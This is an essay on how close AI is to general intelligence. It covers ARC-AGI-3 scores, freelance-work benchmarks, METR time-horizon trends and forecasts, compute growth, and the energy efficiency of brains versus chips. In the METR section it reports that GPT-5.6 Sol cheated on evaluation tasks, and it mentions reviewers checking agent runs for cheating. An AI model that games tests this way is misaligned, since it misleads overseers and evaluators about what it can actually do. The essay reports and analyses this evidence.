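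| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved, but got less than two-thirds of the possible score when it was not, even at the maximum setting. Astra evidently could work out the games but was poor at choosing what to write down for later.

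The 99.9% score compares Astra with people under more similar conditions, because human players kept their memories between moves. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. A harness with hints can produce very misleading scores. The Decoder reports that in one test, Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

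Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports suspicion about the published score changing from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% at the launch. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, at different settings, so OpenAI seems to have switched to its best result. That is a bit flattering, but it hardly affects the comparison with people.

Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It doesn't specify the harness used for each, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above Astra's best Standard score, so the newer scores probably come from the more generous harness too.

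ARC Prize does not regard either of Astra's scores as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is often not true in ordinary life. ARC Prize gave this warning when it launched the test, before any model did well, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's scores. It wrongly predicted that people would continue to need fewer actions than machines. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

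Astra's notes also give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and the planned order of moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was delighted, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world. He wants to know how robust the ability is, and expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to check.

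### Freelance work and a bet on ten tasks

Results on paid work support his suspicion. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of real freelance projects. Judges compare an AI agent's work with a human professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra can solve nearly every ARC game, but it fell short of the professional on about four projects in five.

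The index sets a higher standard than human-level AI in the ordinary sense. A good translator, like nearly everyone else, would probably fail most projects from other trades, so a score of 41.3% may exceed what any one person could achieve across the index. But on more than half the projects, a client would still have done better to hire a specialist. The score therefore falls well short of OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

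Astra's other results are just as uneven. Live Science reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of expert mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests routine business tasks across several applications. It scored level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but did worse at customer service and at reasoning over long documents. A person who can do research mathematics can usually learn customer service fairly easily.

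Marcus has a bet about what would count as general. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain the stakes: if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. A forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, copies out the full list and suggests that the tasks fall into three groups:

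| Whose abilities | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most able people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn any published proof into a form a computer can check |

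Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of these tasks. Chatbots can discuss novels, but the tasks demand reliability across nearly every case. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI used Astra to put its Navier-Stokes proof into checkable form. That is impressive, but it is one proof, and the task covers arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature.

Forrester's complaint about superintelligence partly applies here. To complete eight tasks, AI must do at least two of the four in the last group, and most people couldn't do any of those. Marcus could therefore win even if AI matched ordinary adults. The four tasks in the first group would be a better test of human-level AI, and a system that kept failing them would have a serious gap in its abilities.

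### Ten abilities of an educated adult

The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on which mental abilities vary together. The definition takes ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth 10% of the total score. An AI system takes adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

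GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, and 7 for reasoning about new problems. It got 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, and 3 for speed. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

The project's website still lists only those two models, so the 57% is a year out of date. Present models would very likely do better on one of the reasoning tests, which involves inferring hidden rules from feedback, much as ARC-AGI-3 does. It is harder to predict whether they would still score zero for memory, because companies now add storage to their models that GPT-5's testers may not have counted.

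*A Definition of AGI* takes the ordinary average of the ten scores, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions this choice. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give that system zero. A zero seems too harsh, since a computer can make up for some weaknesses with other strengths. But the geometric mean better reflects the idea that a general intelligence can't lack a basic ability.

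### What is missing, and why

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a similar list of gaps in an April interview. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he thinks AI still needs to learn continually, remember better, reason without basic mistakes and perform more consistently. He treats all of these as problems for AI researchers. He also expects AGI within two or three years, which would make little sense if he thought it needed undiscovered physics.

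Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while doing a job. A language model learns during training, when a program adjusts billions of numbers called weights, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. A new employee who is told how the boss likes a report will remember next month, but a model can use that instruction later only if somebody saves it and includes it in the model's input. Developers could keep adjusting the weights, but new training tends to degrade what the model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary chips can clearly support learning, since training already runs on them. Developers lack a dependable method for updating a model safely in small steps.

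Long-term memory has a similar explanation. A cheap disk can hold far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, but the system has to choose what to keep and recognise when an old fact has become relevant. Astra's trouble with the Standard harness is a measured example. Better software can help a lot, as the adapter showed, but the adapter preserved memories only within a single game, and remembering the right things over a year of work is much harder.

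Consistency matters most in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Live Science reports that on OpenAI's own tests, the rate at which the model made things up fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51% on a different and evidently much harder test. The rates from the two tests aren't comparable, but both fell a lot from one model to its successor. If errors came from a missing physical process, it would be odd for a new round of training to remove so many.

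Physical skill is another gap, but AGI in the sense of almost all cognitive tasks doesn't require it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave it out because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. But some researchers think machines will not understand the world properly until they learn from it more directly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, set out this view in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice when machines need far more experience. He answers that people already have a model of how the world behaves, and he proposes that machines build one by watching and predicting. LeCun therefore blames both the design of present systems and their training data, and he doesn't call for new physics.

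François Chollet, who created the original ARC test and co-founded ARC Prize, has long stressed how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize (2025) reviewed methods that let a program repeatedly improve its own answers, which are also algorithmic ideas, and wrote that AGI still required new ones. So researchers who disagree sharply about how far language models can go still look for the missing parts in software and training. This doesn't prove Penrose wrong, since AI researchers naturally look for solutions in their own field. But the sudden rise in ARC scores should make people wary of attributing a machine's failure to a law of nature. A few months before Astra, near-zero scores could easily have been taken as evidence that computers don't understand unfamiliar situations.

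### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a test that comes closer to what Penrose cares about. According to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, researchers would train a system only on knowledge from up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This test resembles asking a machine to reinvent forcing from mathematics written before 1963, except that the system would have to find a theory that fits nature.

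The system would have earlier work to build on. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The remaining steps were to recognize that these belonged together and to find the right equations.

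Judges could check the answer's numerical predictions. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. General relativity, his finished theory, gives about twice that because it includes the curvature of space. A system that answered 0.83 might only be repeating his 1911 paper, but one that derived roughly 1.7, and also accounted for the extra 43 seconds of arc per century in the shift of Mercury's orbit, would have gone beyond everything in its training data.

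As with the forcing experiment, researchers would have to keep later texts out, and a failure might only mean that the system had too little to read. A failure also wouldn't count against human-level AI, since almost no human could pass. A clean success, however, would be hard to reconcile with Penrose's view, because an ordinary computer would have found general relativity, which is about as good an example of deep physical understanding as anyone could name.

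### What a high score leaves open

The questions in any test, or close copies of them, can get into a model's training data, and the model can then score well from memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report top scores only on tasks they haven't published. But even unpublished tasks usually have to be sent to a company's computers to test its model, which is why ARC Prize calls some of its sets "semi-private". Developers can also train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles without using any from the test, which teaches it a real skill, but perhaps a narrower one than the test's name implies.

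Companies also choose how to run the tests. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats a test with small changes to the instructions, software or computing budget and publishes the best result. A customer who uses the model once with ordinary settings should expect worse results than the best of many runs. Reuel and Hardy also noticed that OpenAI changed Astra's published rate of made-up answers from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back.

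Even with secret questions and fair settings, tests would still have a sampling problem, because nobody has a list of everything people do with their minds from which to pick tasks at random. If such a list existed and a system passed all 300 tasks picked from it at random, statisticians could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 1% of the tasks on the list. Test designers instead choose tasks that are easy to describe and mark, so benchmarks seldom test whether a system notices that a colleague is upset or that a client has asked for the wrong thing. Employers who give AI systems whole jobs for months at a time will see them face many tasks that no test designer thought of, and the results will be better evidence of generality than another perfect benchmark score.

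## What measured trends in AI imply about timing

Hardly anyone has left an AI system in charge of a whole job for months, so forecasters instead look at the length of the tasks that AI can finish by itself. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures this as a time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the person.

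METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and uses expert estimates where it has no reliable timings.
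3. An AI agent, meaning a model plus software that gives it tools, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

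Measured time horizons have grown very fast, from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But the confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus could do some of METR's hardest tasks. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR dropped those runs, and over 270 if cheating counted as success.

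METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

The doubling time depends on the start date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling every seven months over six years. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) got 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. These rates are more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR handles the human timings and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in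 the timings, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

### From 16 hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. Starting from May 2026, that gives the dates in the middle column:

| Doubling time | Month-long task, 50% success | Month-long task, 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 130.8 days | July 2027 | December 2029 |
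| 196.5 days | March 2028 | September 2031 |

The last column addresses Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. These values make b equal to 1 in METR's curve, so 99% success requires tasks 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for Mythos Preview. To do month-long tasks with 99% reliability, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 16,500 hours, or eight years of full-time work. That is 6.6 doublings beyond a one-month 50% horizon, which add between two and four years.

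METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. METR (2026) warns that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so the extreme end doesn't deserve much trust. METR still expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend.

The dates are still fairly robust to errors in the starting point. If the true horizon were a tenth as long, each date would be 14 to 21 months later. For AI to become able to do month-long tasks reliably only after 2036, the doubling time would have to average nearly 13 months from now on, about twice the slower of METR's two estimates. But these are software tasks with clear goals, and AGI also has to handle almost all the other mental work people do.

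### Tidy tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. The tasks rarely involve a scarce resource or a penalty for mistakes, and never involve another person. METR accepts much of this. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels.

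Evidence from real work supports Witkin's complaint. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of how researchers at AI companies use their companies' own agents. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

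A fixed 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems to, because it is five doublings, or two to three years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, allows a rough check. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range of task lengths gives the two lower rows:

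| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Although the work was messy, the 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, doubled about every five months, a rate between METR's two. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. Agents therefore improved much more at long tasks than in their reliability on short ones. If the 80% horizon kept growing that slowly, agents would not complete month-long tasks 80% of the time until about 2041.

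Four rounded percentages are too little evidence to predict a date. Researchers probably also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, these percentages seem to support Marcus's worry about reliability more than METR's graph does, since the 50% and 80% horizons on that graph have risen at similar rates.

### Growth in computing power

Growth in computing power underlies the growth in abilities. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI figures from February 2026 showing that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In August, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cited Epoch's estimate that data centres held about 20 million AI chips, a number set to double roughly every nine months.

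Epoch estimates that the total capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak calculating speed grew 2.6-fold (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). An agent working on a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, and Nvidia's newer chips are much better at this. By Epoch's calculation, one GB300 chip can do the work of eight older H200s. Real software may get less out of the chip. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 ran at about half the calculated rate. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next chip should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

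Some sources of growth in training can't last either. Heffernan lists three that Epoch has measured since 2018: more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer training runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). If runs take three months now and keep lengthening at that rate, they would take nearly two years by 2031, and a model would be out of date before it was finished. Money may run short too. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), five big technology companies spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. At Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, this spending now exceeds the cash their operations bring in, so they increasingly depend on outside investors. Electricity could also become a limit.

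*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown for a different reason. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct results. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of computing power, companies could expand it very quickly by taking chips from other work. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power.

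If these limits made every doubling of the time horizon take twice as long from May 2026, AI would first complete month-long tasks at 99% reliability between mid-2033 and early 2037. That would make arrival by 2036 uncertain, even for software.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Automated research could instead speed up progress. If AI does part of the work of improving AI, the next model arrives sooner and can do a larger part, and so on. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

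OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people give them, but success varies by kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI says people are still central to the research.

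AI's uneven success across tasks limits how much it can speed up research. If AI did 46% of all the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. OpenAI's 46% covers tasks of one length rather than all the work, and people still spend time writing instructions and checking results. Experiments also need chips, so a company's million automated researchers could still have to wait for a free computer.

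METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure the overall effect. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as a year before, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The company's internal test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

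Outsiders can't check that 80% figure. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Given OpenAI's figures, it would be surprising if AI were contributing nothing, but the estimate of how much it contributes still rests largely on METR's judgement.

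### A model that combines the trends

The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built a forecasting model from these trends. It tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI automates more of the research, which makes software improve faster. The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

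The original version used METR's time horizons to work out how much effective compute this would take. Its predicted date depended heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this setting could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Small differences between doublings compound. Ten doublings take 43 months at a steady 4.3 months each, 28 months if each takes 10% less time than the last, and 69 months if each takes 10% more. The existing data can hardly distinguish these cases. METR's own model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research in about 2032.

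Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accept that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates are a present speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 times for an automated coder. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months from August 2026. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

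| Assumption changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| It needs a speed-up of 32 times | September 2028 |
| The present speed-up is 4 times | September 2027 |
| The present speed-up is 1.2 times | May 2029 |
| The doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |

The timing depends heavily on the pace and very little on how an automated coder is defined. The evidence for the pace is weak, because it comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their own work. A METR experiment found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks that is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

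In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's findings at Anthropic. They calculate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given this less than a 4% chance. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave that a 50% chance before 2029. The 2027 date depends mainly on one estimate, and the best evidence for that estimate is secret. If AI's true contribution were nearer the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

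Forecasts like these have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, and by early March thought this much too low. None of these errors was big enough to move a forecast from 2028 to after 2036, but a wrong assumption about whether doublings get easier could be.

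### A proof that learning is intractable

Some researchers think no amount of investment or automated research will be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows unmanageably as the situations get more complex. Their assumptions favour the developer, who can get perfect samples of what people do in various situations and wants only a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They show that any efficient method of finding such a program would also solve a computer science problem at least as hard as a large family of famously difficult ones. Almost nobody expects an efficient solution to those problems, so the researchers conclude that there is no efficient way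 to learn human-like behaviour either.

Michael Guerzhoy's 2024 reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, finds an unjustified assumption about the data in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. The proof lets the pairs of situations and behaviours follow practically any pattern, including patterns built to be hard to learn, but human behaviour is one particular pattern with a lot of structure. A child can learn to add from a few hundred examples because addition follows rules, whereas nobody could learn a random telephone directory from half of its entries. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human-like behaviour is hard to learn for the systems engineers use, which are better at finding some patterns than others.

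Guerzhoy's objection seems right, partly because language models' replies resemble human ones far more often than chance, which is all the theorem requires. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the resemblance is superficial and breaks down in unfamiliar situations. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about particular systems. AGI also needs to be competent rather than human-like. And if learning from examples were intractable, the obstacle would be the time needed to find the right program, which is no reason to look for new physics.

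### Ceilings that a trend cannot show

A barrier could still exist even though one impossibility proof failed, and a rising trend line can't rule it out. METR fits an exponential to its data because it sees no sign of slowing, but it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling reached. If time horizons were going to level off at 160 hours, about a month of work, the growth rate at 16 hours would be only 10% lower than at the beginning. ErnestScribbler's variations on METR's method shift the doubling time by almost that much. So the data up to Mythos Preview fit a permanent plateau at month-long tasks nearly as well as they fit a rapid advance to year-long ones.

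There might also be a barrier that the graph doesn't measure. If Penrose is right that some kinds of understanding need physics that chips lack, horizons could keep doubling on every task that doesn't require such understanding. METR's November update begins to cover work where success is harder to define. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. One round of results can't show whether an ability is improving slowly or not at all, but repeating the tests on the next few generations of models could.

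## Whether the chips of today are efficient enough

A computer might in principle match a person but need a power station to do it. Engineers would then have to replace ordinary chips with hardware that works differently, so AGI would need "new principles" of engineering but no new laws of nature. This worry is plausible because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip draws about 1,000.

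### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Imagine a memory made of a single gas molecule in a box of volume V at temperature T. A partition keeps the molecule in the left half, which stands for 0, or the right half, which stands for 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. To do this, remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. One molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/v in a volume v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the work required is

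W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The temperature stays the same, so the molecule gains no energy and all the work ends up as heat in the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit.

No other kind of memory can do better, because of the second law of thermodynamics. Erasure halves the number of states the memory might be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. They gain Q/T by absorbing heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

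AI chips mostly do floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and each operation can erase many bits. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers and keeps only a 4-bit answer erases at least four bits, and it also discards intermediate results. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites an estimate that the most efficient digital multipliers erase 8n² bits for n-bit numbers, which is 128 bits for 4-bit numbers and 512 for 8-bit ones. Real chips erase about one bit whenever a transistor switches. But a circuit that kept enough information to run backwards would not have to erase anything.

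It is hard to use the Landauer limit to work out how much computing a brain does, because nobody knows how many bit erasures the brain needs for each useful step. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith compares the method to estimating the number of bricks in an old bridge from the amount of mortar its builders used, which fails if the bridge is made of steel.

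### Operations per joule

Carlsmith's preferred estimate starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second are enough to match the brain. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. Scaling up from computer models of the retina gives a higher range, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, but he trusts it less, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

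Dividing his range by 20 watts gives the brain's efficiency, which can be compared with that of chips:

| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, at 10¹³ operations a second | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Nvidia H100 chip, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin data centre, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin data centre, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Estimated ceiling for ordinary transistors, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
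| Brain, at 10¹⁷ operations a second | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer limit, at 128 erasures per 4-bit multiplication | About 3 × 10¹⁸ |

The Vera Rubin figures come from Nvidia's peak specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newest processors, and real programs run slower. Even so, the table shows that nobody knows whether brains or chips are more efficient. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a 2022 chip is already more efficient than the brain. In the middle, the brain is about four times as efficient as the new 4-bit hardware. At the top, the brain is about 360 times as efficient as that hardware, and slightly more efficient than ordinary transistors may ever be.

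The ceiling comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the technology used in nearly all digital chips. They add up two costs:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy lost per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. A transistor that switched at the Landauer limit would make constant errors, so Ho and colleagues let Q range from about 10 to a few hundred times that limit. They let N range from 30, for a bare 4-bit multiplier, to 3,000, for one with all the control circuits a practical chip needs. The second term is the energy used to charge the wires between transistors, where C is the electrical capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of each wire and V is the voltage. With every quantity at the middle of its range, each term comes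 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The published estimate is lower because Ho and colleagues sampled each full range, and the larger term in a given sample makes up most of the total.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. For 16-bit operations, which need about 16 times as much energy, the estimate is 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

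### A data centre and 47 million brains

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 megawatts of power for its computers, enough to run about 47 million human brains at 20 watts each. By November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it in power, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity.

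The comparison shows how little power a brain uses, but not how many people's work the site could do. That depends on how much computing human-level work requires. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site has the capacity of 1.11 million H100s and cost $35.8 billion. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If the equipment lasts five years and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, both figures that Ho and colleagues use for a single chip, then one artificial worker would cost:

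| Operations a second per worker | Workers at Colossus 2 | Power per worker | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 110 million | 9 watts | Under 1 cent |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.1 million | 850 watts | About 80 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 11,000 | 85 kilowatts | About $80 |
| 10²¹ | 1 | 850 megawatts | About $800,000 |

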